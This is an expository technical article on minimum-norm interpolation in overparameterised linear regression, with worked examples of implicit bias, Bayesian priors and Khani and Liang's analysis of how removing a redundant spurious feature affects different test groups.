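# What minimum-norm fits assume about directions the training data never show

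## Fitting fewer examples than weights

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of input features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Training means choosing weights whose predictions match a set of examples with known answers. Enough independent examples determine the weights uniquely. With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Researchers call such a model overparameterised.

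Much of the interest in the linear case comes from neural networks, many of which are overparameterised. According to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, training a deep network to zero training error can improve its results on new data, which classical theory does not predict. Researchers then found the same effect in linear regression with more features than examples, where the algebra is short and exact.

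Perfect fits agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, so choosing among them requires another criterion. A common choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit the training data exactly. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that ordinary training methods often arrive at a minimum-norm fit even when no one specifies it.

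### One example, two weights

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, consider a case with two features and one training example, z = [1,0], with target y = 2. The prediction is θ₁·1 + θ₂·0, so any weights with θ₁ = 2 fit perfectly, whatever θ₂ is.

| Weights | Prediction for the training input [1,0] | Prediction for a new input [0,1] | Length |
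| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [2,0] | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| [2,2] | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| [2,−3] | 2 | −3 | 3.61 |
| [2,10] | 2 | 10 | 10.20 |

In Khani and Liang's example, the shortest perfect fit is [2,0], but the true weights are [2,2]. It is therefore off by 2 on the input [0,1], and the training data can't be used to detect this error.

In this example, the minimum-norm rule gives weight zero to the feature that never appeared in training, but that result depends on the choice of training input. If the input is instead z = [1,1] and y is still 2, the perfect fits are the weights that add up to 2, such as [2,0], [0,2], [3,−1] and [1,1]. Each of them equals [1,1] + t[1,−1] for some number t and has squared length 2 + 2t², so the shortest is [1,1].

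Both features appeared in training this time, and both got a nonzero weight. But their values were always equal, so the training data never showed the direction [1,−1]. If the true weights are [2,0], the fit still gives both features equal weight, even though only the first matters, and it predicts 1 for the input [1,0] when the right answer is 2. Training data can therefore miss a direction even when every feature varies. In a data set with 100 examples and 1,000 features, the examples will miss at least 900 independent directions.

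### The shortest fit in general

Let n be the number of training examples and d the number of features, with n < d. The matrix Z has the training inputs as its rows, and the column Y contains the targets, so a perfect fit is any θ with Zθ = Y. The seen directions are the subspace that the training inputs span. The unseen directions are all vectors v with Zv = 0, which are the vectors at right angles to every training input.

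Any weight vector θ splits in exactly one way into a seen part a and an unseen part b. The unseen part has no effect on the training predictions, because Zb = 0. All perfect fits share the same a, since the difference between any two of them solves Zv = 0. Because a and b are at right angles, ‖θ‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², so the shortest perfect fit is the one with b = 0.

To compute it, write a as a combination of training inputs, a = Zᵀc. Then Zθ = Y becomes ZZᵀc = Y, and solving for c gives

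θ̂ = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y.

The inverse exists as long as no training input is a linear combination of the others. *Task Shift* (2025) points out that this holds with probability one for Gaussian inputs.

Now suppose the targets come without noise from some true weights θ∗, so that Y = Zθ∗. The formula turns into

θ̂ = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zθ∗ = Πθ∗, where Π = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z.

Π is the projection onto the seen directions. It leaves a seen vector unchanged and sends an unseen one to zero, and I − Π does the reverse. The minimum-norm fit therefore recovers the seen part of the true weights exactly and sets the unseen part to zero. For the training input [1,1], Π is the two-by-two matrix with ½ in every entry, and it turns true weights of [2,0] into [1,1], as before.

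### Why training ends up there

Gradient descent lowers the squared error ½‖Zθ − Y‖² by stepping against its gradient, Zᵀ(Zθ − Y). This gradient is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the current error on that example, so every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay within the seen directions. With a small enough step size, the training error goes to zero and the weights converge to the minimum-norm fit, which is the only perfect fit within the seen directions. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives this argument, and its conclusion also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from only some of the examples.

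With the training input [1,1], a target of 2 and a step size of 0.25, the weights go from [0,0] to [0.5,0.5], then to [0.75,0.75] and [0.875,0.875], halving the remaining distance to [1,1] each time. Every step is a multiple of the input, so the weights cannot move along [1,−1].

This procedure has no penalty on large weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) stresses that the preference for small-norm solutions comes entirely from the starting weights. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that gradient descent from other starting weights keeps whatever component they had in directions the training data never show.

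All this is proved for linear models, but for deep networks it is closer to a motivation. Khani and Liang cite earlier work as showing that gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution, while the Stanford AI Lab post on the same research says only that the earlier work "speculates" this.

Ridge regression adds a penalty, minimising ‖Zθ − Y‖² + λ‖θ‖² for some λ > 0. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so λθ = Zᵀ(Y − Zθ), and the solution is again a combination of training inputs. It equals θ = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y, which tends to the minimum-norm fit as λ falls to zero. In the [1,1] example both weights equal 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 2, about 0.95 at λ = 0.1, and about 0.995 at λ = 0.01.

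Setting λ to exactly zero is a different problem from letting it approach zero, because at zero all the perfect fits tie. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) explains the limit by dividing the whole objective by λ, which doesn't change where its minimum is. The weight on the penalty then stays fixed while the weight on any misfit grows without bound, so the limit is the perfect fit with the smallest penalty.

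### Where the test error comes from

For a new input z the right answer is θ∗ᵀz and the prediction is (Πθ∗)ᵀz. The gap between them is θ∗ᵀ(I − Π)z. Squaring it and averaging over the test inputs gives

test error = θ∗ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ∗, where Σ = E[zzᵀ].

All of the error comes from the unseen directions. The formula takes the part of the true weights that training missed, (I − Π)θ∗, and weights it by how much the test inputs vary there. (Σ goes by the name of test covariance, but nobody has subtracted the mean, so a constant offset along an unseen direction counts as well.)

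For the training input [1,0] and true weights [2,2], the missed part is [0,2], and the test error is four times the average of z₂². For the training input [1,1] and true weights [2,0], the missed part is [1,−1], and the test error is the average of (z₁ − z₂)². Even with the same model and true weights, this second error depends on how the two features are related in the test population. If each feature has mean zero and variance 1, the error is 0 when the features are always equal, 2 when they are independent, and 4 when each is always the negative of the other.

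A version of this result holds for a single test input, without averaging. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, bound the squared error by the product of the squared distance from the new input to the span of the training inputs and the increase in the squared length of the minimum-norm fit if it had to fit the new example too. For one test point the bound holds with equality, a result they credit to Liang and Recht (2023). In the example above, with training input [1,1] and true weights [2,0], the input [1,0] lies at squared distance ½ from the training span. Adding it to the training set would change the fit from [1,1] to [2,0], and its squared length from 2 to 4. The product is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the squared error, (1 − 2)² = 1.

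Raginsky and Recht introduce probability only afterwards. Suppose the training and test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, each with norm at most R, and some θ∗ fits all of them. Then the expected squared error is at most ‖θ∗‖²R²/n for at least one training-set size up to n, though not necessarily for every size. So more data from the same source eventually makes the choice among perfect fits matter less, and this happens sooner when ‖θ∗‖ is small.

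### Zero as a prior belief

The Stanford AI Lab post says that different models make different "assumptions" about the unseen directions; the quotation marks are in the original. The word applies exactly in two settings.

One interpretation of the minimum-norm fit is Bayesian. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². This prior is the same in every direction, so the seen and unseen parts of the weight vector are independent. Noiseless data determine the seen part exactly but give no information about the unseen part, which keeps its prior distribution, with mean zero and variance τ² in every unseen direction. The posterior, meaning the belief after seeing the data, therefore has mean Πθ∗, which is the minimum-norm fit, and covariance τ²(I − Π).

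The posterior variance of the prediction at an input z is τ²‖(I − Π)z‖². After training on [1,1], this variance is zero at [1,1]. At [1,0] it is τ²/2, half its value before training, and at [1,−1] it is unchanged at 2τ².

The correspondence extends well beyond linear regression. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) presents it for Gaussian processes, which are Gaussian priors over whole functions, and cites Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970) for it. The paper also points out that the variance, oddly, depends on which inputs were in the training set but not on the target values observed there. This follows from assuming the prior is correct. If it isn't, the stated uncertainty can be badly off, so the paper recommends using the observed values to tune the prior. In the linear case, maximum likelihood would set τ² to ‖θ̂‖²/n, which changes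 the error bars but not the fit, since τ does not appear in the posterior mean.

Ridge regression follows from the same Gaussian prior, with variance τ² on each weight, when the targets have Gaussian noise of variance σ². The posterior mean is then the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ², and it approaches the minimum-norm fit as σ² goes to zero.

The prior's "equal variances" are a substantive assumption, and one that depends on the units. Suppose the training input is [1,1] with target 2, and the second feature is then recorded in units a third as large, so that the input becomes [1,3]. The minimum-norm fit is now [0.2,0.6], which is [0.2,1.8] in the old units, whereas the original fit was [1,1]. Both fit the example perfectly. Changing the units has the same effect as using a prior that gives the second weight nine times the variance of the first. Adding a redundant feature or choosing another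 norm also changes the prior. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) selects among perfect fits using a family of priors, one for each of a range of norms, in which the Gaussian prior corresponds to the Euclidean norm.

Under this prior, zero is the best guess for the unseen part of the weights, but that part is unlikely to be close to zero. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the true weights have an average squared length of 1,000τ², and the seen part accounts for 100τ² of that. The minimum-norm fit therefore has, on average, a tenth of the squared length of the weights it estimates. Someone who holds the prior expects the true weights to be much longer than the fit, but has no idea which direction the unseen part points in.

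### Zero as the middle of what is possible

The other setting uses no probabilities. Suppose that, apart from the data, we know only that the true weights have length at most r. The weights that remain possible are θ̂ + v, where θ̂ is the minimum-norm fit, v is unseen, and ‖v‖² ≤ r² − ‖θ̂‖². They form a ball centred on θ̂ that extends only along the unseen directions.

That makes θ̂ the safest answer, because if θ̂ + v is possible, so is θ̂ − v, and any answer closer to one of them is farther from the other. Mathematicians use the term optimal recovery for the task of finding the answer with the smallest worst-case error over everything consistent with the data and the prior knowledge. Raginsky and Recht trace this analysis of minimum-norm interpolation to Golomb and Weinberger (1959).

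Suppose again that the training input is [1,1] with target 2, and let r = 2. The possible weights form the line segment from [2,0] to [0,2], and the minimum-norm fit is its midpoint, [1,1]. For the input [1,0], the right answer could be anything from 0 to 2, and the fit predicts 1. For [1,−1], it could be anything from −2 to 2, and the fit predicts 0.

Binev, Bonito and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Learning*, observe that without a restriction such as the bound r, no method has a performance guarantee, because the error can be arbitrarily large for a function that satisfies the data. Even with the bound, no method can reduce the worst-case error below a certain level. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, describe "fooling functions", which are zero at every training input. Such a function and its negative produce identical data, so any algorithm must be wrong about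 at least one of them by at least the function's own size. The unseen directions are the linear version of fooling functions. A different rule for choosing among the perfect fits could do better for a particular true function, but not in the worst case.

The guarantee also depends on the norm used to express the prior knowledge. Binev and colleagues note that the minimum-norm fit is exactly central when the norm is Euclidean (that is, when it comes from a Hilbert space). For other norms, the fit's worst error is at most twice the best achievable. Krieg and Ullrich consider functions on a circle that have slope at most 1 and known values at a few points. The minimum-norm answer joins the known points with straight lines, while the true middle is the average of the highest and lowest functions that remain possible, and the two usually differ.

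In the Euclidean case, the Bayesian and worst-case accounts give the same prediction and, before the targets are observed, the same measure of error. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior standard deviation at an input equals the largest error the minimum-norm fit can make there when the truth has length at most 1. For the linear model with τ = 1, both are ‖(I − Π)z‖. The Gaussian variance does not depend on the target values, but the worst-case margin given the targets is ‖(I − Π)z‖ times √(r² − ‖θ̂‖²), which shrinks as the length of the fit approaches the limit r.

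A trained model is normally a single weight vector, which gives predictions without their uncertainty. The fit [1,1] predicts 2 for the input [1,1], where the data determine the answer, and 0 for [1,−1], where they leave it completely open. The two cases can't be distinguished from the weights alone. Distinguishing them requires Π, which has to be computed from the training inputs.

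## One redundant feature and the prior it brings

Machine learning models often rely on parts of the input that should not affect the answer. A classifier for toxic comments may give "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" different scores, and an image classifier may change its label for an object when only the background changes. Researchers call these parts spurious features. A common remedy is to remove them, for example by masking identity terms in comments, but this often lowers accuracy.

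Khani and Liang (ACM FAccT 2021) list two explanations from earlier work. The remaining features may be too noisy or incomplete to determine the answer, or the removal may damage them. The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates the second with a photograph of a weightlifter, where erasing gender information also spoils the weights and the bar.

Their linear setup excludes both explanations, yet removing the spurious feature can still raise the error. The d core features z determine the target exactly, with y = θ∗ᵀz. The spurious feature is one additional number, s = β∗ᵀz. It is redundant because z and β∗ determine it, and removing it leaves z intact. The training data are n triples (z, s, y), with n < d.

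The core model is the minimum-norm fit without s. The full model is the minimum-norm fit with s, so it predicts θᵀz + ws and has the smallest possible value of ‖θ‖² + w². Both fit the training data perfectly.

### The two-feature example with a third input

In the example with training input [1,0], target 2 and true weights [2,2], the core model is [2,0]. Khani and Liang add a spurious feature s with β∗ = [1,α], for any number α. For the training input, s = 1·1 + α·0 = 1.

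A perfect fit now needs θ₁ + w = 2. The core model's solution, θ₁ = 2 and w = 0, still fits and has squared length 4. Splitting the weight equally, with θ₁ = 1 and w = 1, gives the minimum squared length, 2. The second core feature is zero in training, so θ₂ = 0 in both models.

For a new input, however, s depends on z₂. Substituting s = z₁ + αz₂ into the full model's prediction gives

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

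The full model therefore makes the same predictions as a model with no spurious feature and weights [2, α], which are its effective weights. Its prediction is off by (2 − α)z₂, while the core model's is off by 2z₂. If z₂ is ever nonzero in the test data, the full model has the lower error exactly when |α − 2| < 2, or 0 < α < 4.

| α | Effective weights of the full model | Its squared error at [0,1] | Core model's squared error at [0,1] |
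| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | [2,−1] | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | [2,0] | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | [2,1] | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | [2,2] | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | [2,3] | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | [2,5] | 9 | 4 |

The training example is the same in every row because s = 1 for every α. Training therefore always produces θ = [1,0] and w = 1, and the training data can't show whether those weights will do better or worse than the core model.

### The weight on the spurious feature

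The general case takes two steps. The first is to find, for a fixed w, the shortest θ that fits the training data perfectly. If the column S holds the training values of s, a perfect fit requires Zθ = Y − Sw. Since Y = Zθ∗ and S = Zβ∗, the right-hand side is Z(θ∗ − wβ∗). This is the core model's problem with θ∗ − wβ∗ in place of θ∗, so the shortest solution is θ = Π(θ∗ − wβ∗).

Next choose w. Because Π is a projection, ‖Πv‖² = vᵀΠv for any vector v, and the total squared length is

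‖θ‖² + w² = θ∗ᵀΠθ∗ − 2wθ∗ᵀΠβ∗ + w²(1 + β∗ᵀΠβ∗).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

ŵ = θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ / (1 + β∗ᵀΠβ∗).

In the example, Π keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, so θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ = 2, β∗ᵀΠβ∗ = 1 and ŵ = 2/2 = 1. Using the spurious feature lowers the squared length by (θ∗ᵀΠβ∗)²/(1 + β∗ᵀΠβ∗), which is 4/2 = 2 here. The reduction is never negative, because w = 0 is always an option.

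The numerator of ŵ is the inner product of the seen parts of θ∗ and β∗. It is large and positive when the target and the spurious feature depend on the seen directions in similar ways, and negative when they depend on them in opposite ways. The 1 in the denominator comes from the penalty on w, which makes ŵ the ridge solution, with λ = 1, for approximating Πθ∗ by a multiple of Πβ∗. Without the penalty, ŵ would be the least-squares coefficient, which is 2 in the example. The penalty halves it.

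### From seen directions to unseen ones

Substituting s = β∗ᵀz into the full model's prediction gives its effective weights in general:

θ̂ + ŵβ∗ = Πθ∗ − ŵΠβ∗ + ŵβ∗ = Πθ∗ + ŵ(I − Π)β∗.

In the seen directions, both models have the true weights. In the unseen directions, the core model has zero weights and the full model has ŵ times the unseen part of β∗. The full model thus extends the relationship between the target and the spurious feature from the seen directions to the unseen ones, with ŵ positive if they agree in the seen directions and negative if they disagree. This extension may be right or wrong, and its effect on the average error also depends on how much the test inputs vary in each unseen direction.

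The prediction has another useful form. Πβ∗ is the minimum-norm fit for predicting s from z, so the full model's prediction is

(Πθ∗)ᵀz + ŵ(s − (Πβ∗)ᵀz).

This is the core model's prediction plus ŵ times the difference between s and its estimate based on the training data. That difference is zero for every training input. In the example, the core model predicts 2z₁, the estimate of s is z₁, and the difference is αz₂.

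Adding s changes no predictions if β∗ lies entirely in the seen directions. It also changes none if the seen parts of θ∗ and β∗ are at right angles, because then ŵ = 0. This includes the case where s is zero in every training example.

Even an exact copy of a core feature can change the predictions. With the training input [1,1] and target 2, the core model has weights [1,1]. If we add a feature s that copies z₁, the model has three inputs that all equal 1 in training, so the shortest fit puts weight ⅔ on each. The effective weights become [4/3, 2/3], and the prediction for [1,0] rises from 1 to 4/3. This is closer to the right answer if the true weights are [2,0], which give 2, but further from it if they are [0,2], which give 0.

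### The prior on the effective weights

Khani and Liang describe the difference between the two models as one of inductive bias. The corresponding prior follows from their setup, though they do not derive it.

Let φ = θ + wβ∗ be the effective weights. The training data constrain only φ, because Zθ + Sw = Z(θ + wβ∗) = Zφ. Many combinations of θ and w give the same φ, and the full model uses the shortest of them. With θ = φ − wβ∗, the squared length is ‖φ − wβ∗‖² + w². It is smallest at w = β∗ᵀφ/(1 + ‖β∗‖²), where it equals

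‖φ‖² − (β∗ᵀφ)²/(1 + ‖β∗‖²) = φᵀ(I + β∗β∗ᵀ)⁻¹φ.

The last step holds because (I + β∗β∗ᵀ)(I − β∗β∗ᵀ/(1 + ‖β∗‖²)) = I. So among all φ with Zφ = Y, the core model minimises φᵀφ and the full model minimises φᵀ(I + β∗β∗ᵀ)⁻¹φ.

Under a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance K, the perfect fit with the smallest φᵀK⁻¹φ is both the most probable and the posterior mean. Adding the spurious feature therefore changes the prior covariance from I to I + β∗β∗ᵀ, apart from a common factor τ². The same covariance comes directly from the prior on the full model's weights. If w and the entries of θ are independent with variance 1, then θ + wβ∗ has covariance I + β∗β∗ᵀ.

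In the example,

I + β∗β∗ᵀ = [[2, α], [α, 1 + α²]].

The first effective weight has variance 2, and its covariance with the second is α. The training example fixes the first weight at 2, which moves the expected value of the second from 0 to (α/2)·2 = α. The posterior mean is [2,α], as before. Under the core model's prior, the two weights are independent, so the same observation leaves the expected value of the second at 0.

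In general, the full model's prior gives a covariance of Πβ∗β∗ᵀ(I − Π) between the seen and unseen parts of φ. Under this prior, the true weights are the sum of a vector with independent entries and wβ∗, where w is an unknown scalar. The seen weights provide evidence about w, and its posterior mean is ŵ. The same w also multiplies the unseen part of β∗.

This prior does not make the unseen weights any more certain. In the example, the posterior variance of the second weight is 1 + α²/2 in the full model and 1 in the core model. The spurious feature adds α² to the prior variance, and the training example removes only half of that. Choosing the model with the lower posterior variance would therefore favour the core model for every nonzero α, including α = 2, where the full model is exactly right.

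The result also fits the equivalence that Kanagawa and colleagues present for Gaussian processes. They describe a prior by its kernel, which gives the prior covariance between the predictions at two inputs. The kernel is zᵀz′ for the core model and zᵀz′ + ss′ for the full model, so the redundant feature adds the product of its values at the two inputs. With one training example, the posterior mean at a new input is the training target times the kernel between the two inputs, divided by the kernel of the training input with itself. In the example this is 2(z₁ + s)/2 = z₁ + s, the full model's prediction. The calculation uses the values of s but not β∗.

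### How gradient descent reaches the unseen directions

Gradient descent from zero keeps a linear model's weights within the seen directions, yet the effective weights of the full model have an unseen part. Let g = Zᵀ(Zφ − Y) be the gradient for the core weights. The gradient for w is β∗ᵀg. A step of size η changes θ by −ηg and w by −ηβ∗ᵀg, so it changes φ = θ + wβ∗ by

−η(g + β∗β∗ᵀg) = −η(I + β∗β∗ᵀ)g.

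The first term stays within the seen directions. The second is a multiple of β∗, which usually has a component in the unseen directions. In the example, with a step size of 0.25, the effective weights go from [0,0] to [1,0.5α], then to [1.5,0.75α], and approach [2,α].

Multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix P is called preconditioning. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) shows that if P is positive definite, gradient descent from zero converges to φ = PZᵀ(ZPZᵀ)⁻¹Y, the perfect fit with the smallest φᵀP⁻¹φ. Ordinary gradient descent with a redundant feature is the case P = I + β∗β∗ᵀ.

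Amari and colleagues also ask which P is best when the true weights are random. They let the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion, and they require P to have the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the inputs. The part of the error that does not come from label noise is then lowest, on average, when the variances in P match those of the true weights along each eigenvector. So a redundant feature would be useful if, across problems of the same kind, the true weights tended to have a large component along β∗. But they point out that people usually don't know the distribution of the true weights.

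The prior I + β∗β∗ᵀ gives extra variance to the direction [1,α]. On a single problem, the full model can still do worse than the core model even when the true weights have a large component along that direction. This happens in the example with α = 5 and true weights [2,2], because the full model estimates the second weight as 5 instead of 2.

### Feature scale as the strength of the prior

Suppose somebody multiplies the spurious feature by c before training, for instance by changing its units. This replaces β∗ with cβ∗ everywhere. The weight on the scaled feature becomes

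ŵ_c = cθ∗ᵀΠβ∗ / (1 + c²β∗ᵀΠβ∗).

In the effective weights, ŵ_c multiplies c(I − Π)β∗, so the coefficient on the unseen part of the original β∗ is

cŵ_c = c²θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ / (1 + c²β∗ᵀΠβ∗).

The prior covariance is now I + c²β∗β∗ᵀ, so c² sets how strongly the prior ties the unseen weights to the seen ones. At c = 0 the full model reduces to the core model. As c grows, the coefficient approaches its least-squares value, θ∗ᵀΠβ∗/β∗ᵀΠβ∗, if s is nonzero somewhere in the training data. Scaling s by c is equivalent to leaving s alone and changing the penalty on its weight from w² to w²/c².

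In the example, the coefficient is 2c²/(1 + c²), and the true second weight is 2:

| Scale c | Weight on the scaled feature | Second effective weight if α = 1 | Second effective weight if α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 1.98 | 5.94 |

The size of the weight is a poor guide to how much the feature matters. The weight is the same at c = 0.1 and c = 10, but the feature's effect on the second effective weight is 100 times as large at c = 10.

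The best scale c depends on α. With α = 1, a larger c is always better. With α = 3, the second effective weight is exactly right at c = 1/√2, but at c = 2 the full model is worse than the core model. With a negative α, any nonzero c raises the error.

The effect of scale is well known in ridge regression. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) study it for binary features, which have no obvious natural scale. They assume that the features are at right angles after centring. Without noise, the ridge estimate is then the true coefficient times nv/(nv + λ), where v is the variance of the feature. With 1,000 examples and λ = 100, the estimate is 71% of the true coefficient for a feature that equals 1 in half of the examples, but only 9% for one that equals 1 in 1% of them. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raises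 the estimate to 91% of the true coefficient for both.

The effect of scale disappears in that setting as λ falls to zero, but it remains when there are more weights than examples (see the formula for cŵ_c). Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalisation is part of the model, not just preprocessing, and their conclusion seems at least as strong here. In one experiment, Khani and Liang attached a spurious feature to the pixels of a photograph, a binary variable for whether a celebrity wears earrings. They tuned a multiplier for this feature, according to the Stanford AI Lab post.

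Training error can't be used to tune c, because the fit is perfect for every c. We can instead choose the c that makes the observed targets most probable. The prior covariance of the training targets is τ²(ZZᵀ + c²SSᵀ), so this method can use evidence that the target and the spurious feature agree in the seen directions. But this expression does not contain the unseen part of β∗, so it provides no evidence about whether they also agree in the unseen directions. Checking that requires labelled examples that vary in those directions.

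### What the calculation requires

The trained model contains no estimate of the unseen part of β∗. Khani and Liang write its weight on s in terms of the training data alone:

ŵ = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S).

The training values S = Zβ∗ determine Πβ∗ but not (I − Π)β∗. Information about (I − Π)β∗ enters only at test time, through the value of s given with each new input. The person training the model can therefore adopt the prior I + β∗β∗ᵀ by adding a column to the data, without knowing what the prior assumes about the unseen directions, which is unusual for a prior.

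The effective weights describe the full model only as long as s equals β∗ᵀz. If s is missing at test time and someone enters zero, the full model in the example predicts 1 for the input [1,0], although it trained on that input with target 2. Building the effective weights into a model that does not take s as an input requires knowing β∗. Khani and Liang recover β∗ from additional unlabeled examples of z and s. In the noiseless case, d linearly independent examples are enough.

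The absence of noise also matters. If the target in the example is 2 + e, where e is a measurement error, then θ₁ and w are both 1 + e/2, and the effective weights are [2 + e, α(1 + e/2)]. The core model's weights would be [2 + e, 0]. With the spurious feature, the measurement error also changes the weight in the unseen direction, and the change is greater when α is large.

The substitution works only because s is an exact linear function of z. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses spurious features that are correlated with the core features but also vary independently of them. In that setting, no effective weights on z alone can reproduce the model's predictions.

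## Which test groups gain or lose when the feature is removed

A group is a part of the test population with its own covariance Σ. Removing the spurious feature s changes predictions only in the unseen directions, so it can affect the test error of different groups differently. Khani and Liang give the exact condition under which removal raises a group's error in their Proposition 1.

### The difference in error

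For a test input z, the core model's error is e_y = θ∗ᵀ(I − Π)z, the part of the target that training missed. Let e_s = β∗ᵀ(I − Π)z be the corresponding part of the spurious feature. The full model's effective weights are Πθ∗ + ŵ(I − Π)β∗, so its error is e_y − ŵe_s. Squaring both errors, averaging over the group and subtracting gives

full error − core error = ŵ²E[e_s²] − 2ŵE[e_y e_s]

= ŵ²β∗ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β∗ − 2ŵθ∗ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β∗.

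As a function of ŵ, this is a parabola. If E[e_s²] is not zero, its lowest point is at

w_g = E[e_y e_s] / E[e_s²],

which is the weight on s that would suit the group best. The parabola crosses zero at 0 and at 2w_g. The full model therefore has the lower error exactly when ŵ lies strictly between 0 and 2w_g, or in other words when ŵ is closer to w_g than zero is.

Khani and Liang state this as two conditions. First, the target and the spurious feature must either agree in both the seen and unseen directions or disagree in both, with the unseen directions weighted by how much the group varies there. Second, |ŵ| must be less than 2|w_g|, because a weight with the correct sign can still do harm if it is more than twice as large as it should be.

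In the two-feature example with true weights [2,2] and β∗ = [1,α], ŵ is always 1 and w_g is 2/α. At α = −1, w_g is −2, so ŵ has the wrong sign. At α = 5, ŵ has the right sign but is too large, because 2w_g is 0.8. At α = 3, 2w_g is 4/3, which is greater than ŵ, so the full model does better.

Unlike ŵ, which is fixed by training, w_g depends on the test group. Estimating it requires labelled examples from that group, but not knowledge of θ∗ or β∗. For each example, e_y is the target minus the core model's prediction, and e_s is s minus its minimum-norm estimate from the training data. Regressing e_y on e_s by least squares, without an intercept, gives an estimate of w_g.

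### Three features, two of them unseen

The two-feature example has only one unseen direction, so all groups in which z₂ varies gain or lose together. Khani and Liang add a third feature to separate the groups. The true weights are θ∗ = [2,2,2], the spurious feature s has weights β∗ = [1,2,−2], and the single training input is [1,0,0], with y = 2 and s = 1.

The core model is [2,0,0]. The full model again splits the weight equally between z₁ and s, with ŵ = 1, so its effective weights are [2,2,−2]. It has the right weight on z₂, but on z₃ it has −2 where the truth is 2. The core model's squared error is (2z₂ + 2z₃)², and the full model's is (4z₃)². On average, these are 4Σ₂₂ + 8Σ₂₃ + 4Σ₃₃ and 16Σ₃₃, so removing s lowers the error exactly when

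Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃.

| Test group | Σ₂₂ | Σ₃₃ | Σ₂₃ | Core error | Full error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only z₂ varies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only z₃ varies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Both vary, uncorrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Both vary, z₂ more | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| z₂ and z₃ always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| z₂ and z₃ always opposite | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 16 |

Removal therefore hurts groups that vary mainly in z₂ and helps those that vary mainly in z₃. The preprint by Khani and Liang and the Stanford AI Lab post have these two groups the wrong way round, and the preprint also misprints the inequality as 2Σ₂₃ + 3Σ₂₂ ≤ Σ₃₃. (The preprint's next sentence correctly observes that the full model recovers the weight on z₂ and does worse than the core model on z₃.)

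An average over the whole population can hide these differences. Suppose that only z₂ varies for 90% of the population and only z₃ for the other 10%, each with a mean square of 1. The full model's overall error is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, and the core model's is 4. Removing s more than doubles the overall error, but it cuts the minority's error from 16 to 4. The two models have the same overall error when the minority makes up a quarter of the population. When the minority is smaller than that, keeping s gives a lower average error, but removing it gives a lower error for the worst-off group.

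### When separate features determine the target and s

Unless β∗ is a multiple of θ∗, knowing θ∗ and β∗ is not enough to guarantee that removing a spurious feature is safe. Corollary 1 of Khani and Liang shows that we can then choose training data and two test sets such that removal raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. This holds even when the target and the spurious feature depend on entirely different core features, so that θ∗ and β∗ are never both nonzero in the same position. The corollary assumes nonzero θ∗ and β∗, at least four features and n < d − 1.

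The condition n < d − 1 leaves at least two unseen directions. Suppose ŵ is not zero and the unseen parts of θ∗ and β∗ are not parallel. Then some unseen direction is orthogonal to the unseen part of θ∗ but not to that of β∗, and only the full model makes an error along it. Another unseen direction is orthogonal to (I − Π)(θ∗ − ŵβ∗) but not to the unseen part of θ∗, and only the core model makes an error along it. So for most training sets that give s any weight, some test groups could gain from removing s and others could lose.

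The proof constructs a training direction and two test directions. For θ∗ = [1,0,0] and β∗ = [0,1,0], these are the training input [1,1,−1] and the test inputs [1,1,2] and [1,−1,0], both orthogonal to it. The target is z₁ and the spurious feature is a copy of z₂, but z₁ and z₂ are equal in training, and the minimum-norm fit spreads the weight over all the features that can fit the target. The core model is [1/3, 1/3, −1/3], and the full model has θ = [1/4, 1/4, −1/4] and w = 1/4.

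| Test input | y | s | Core prediction | Full prediction | Core squared error | Full squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1,1,2] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 9/16 |
| [1,−1,0] | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1 | 25/16 |

A second copy of an irrelevant feature improves the prediction for [1,1,2] because z₁ and z₂ are equal there, as in training. The copy makes the prediction worse for [1,−1,0], where z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs.

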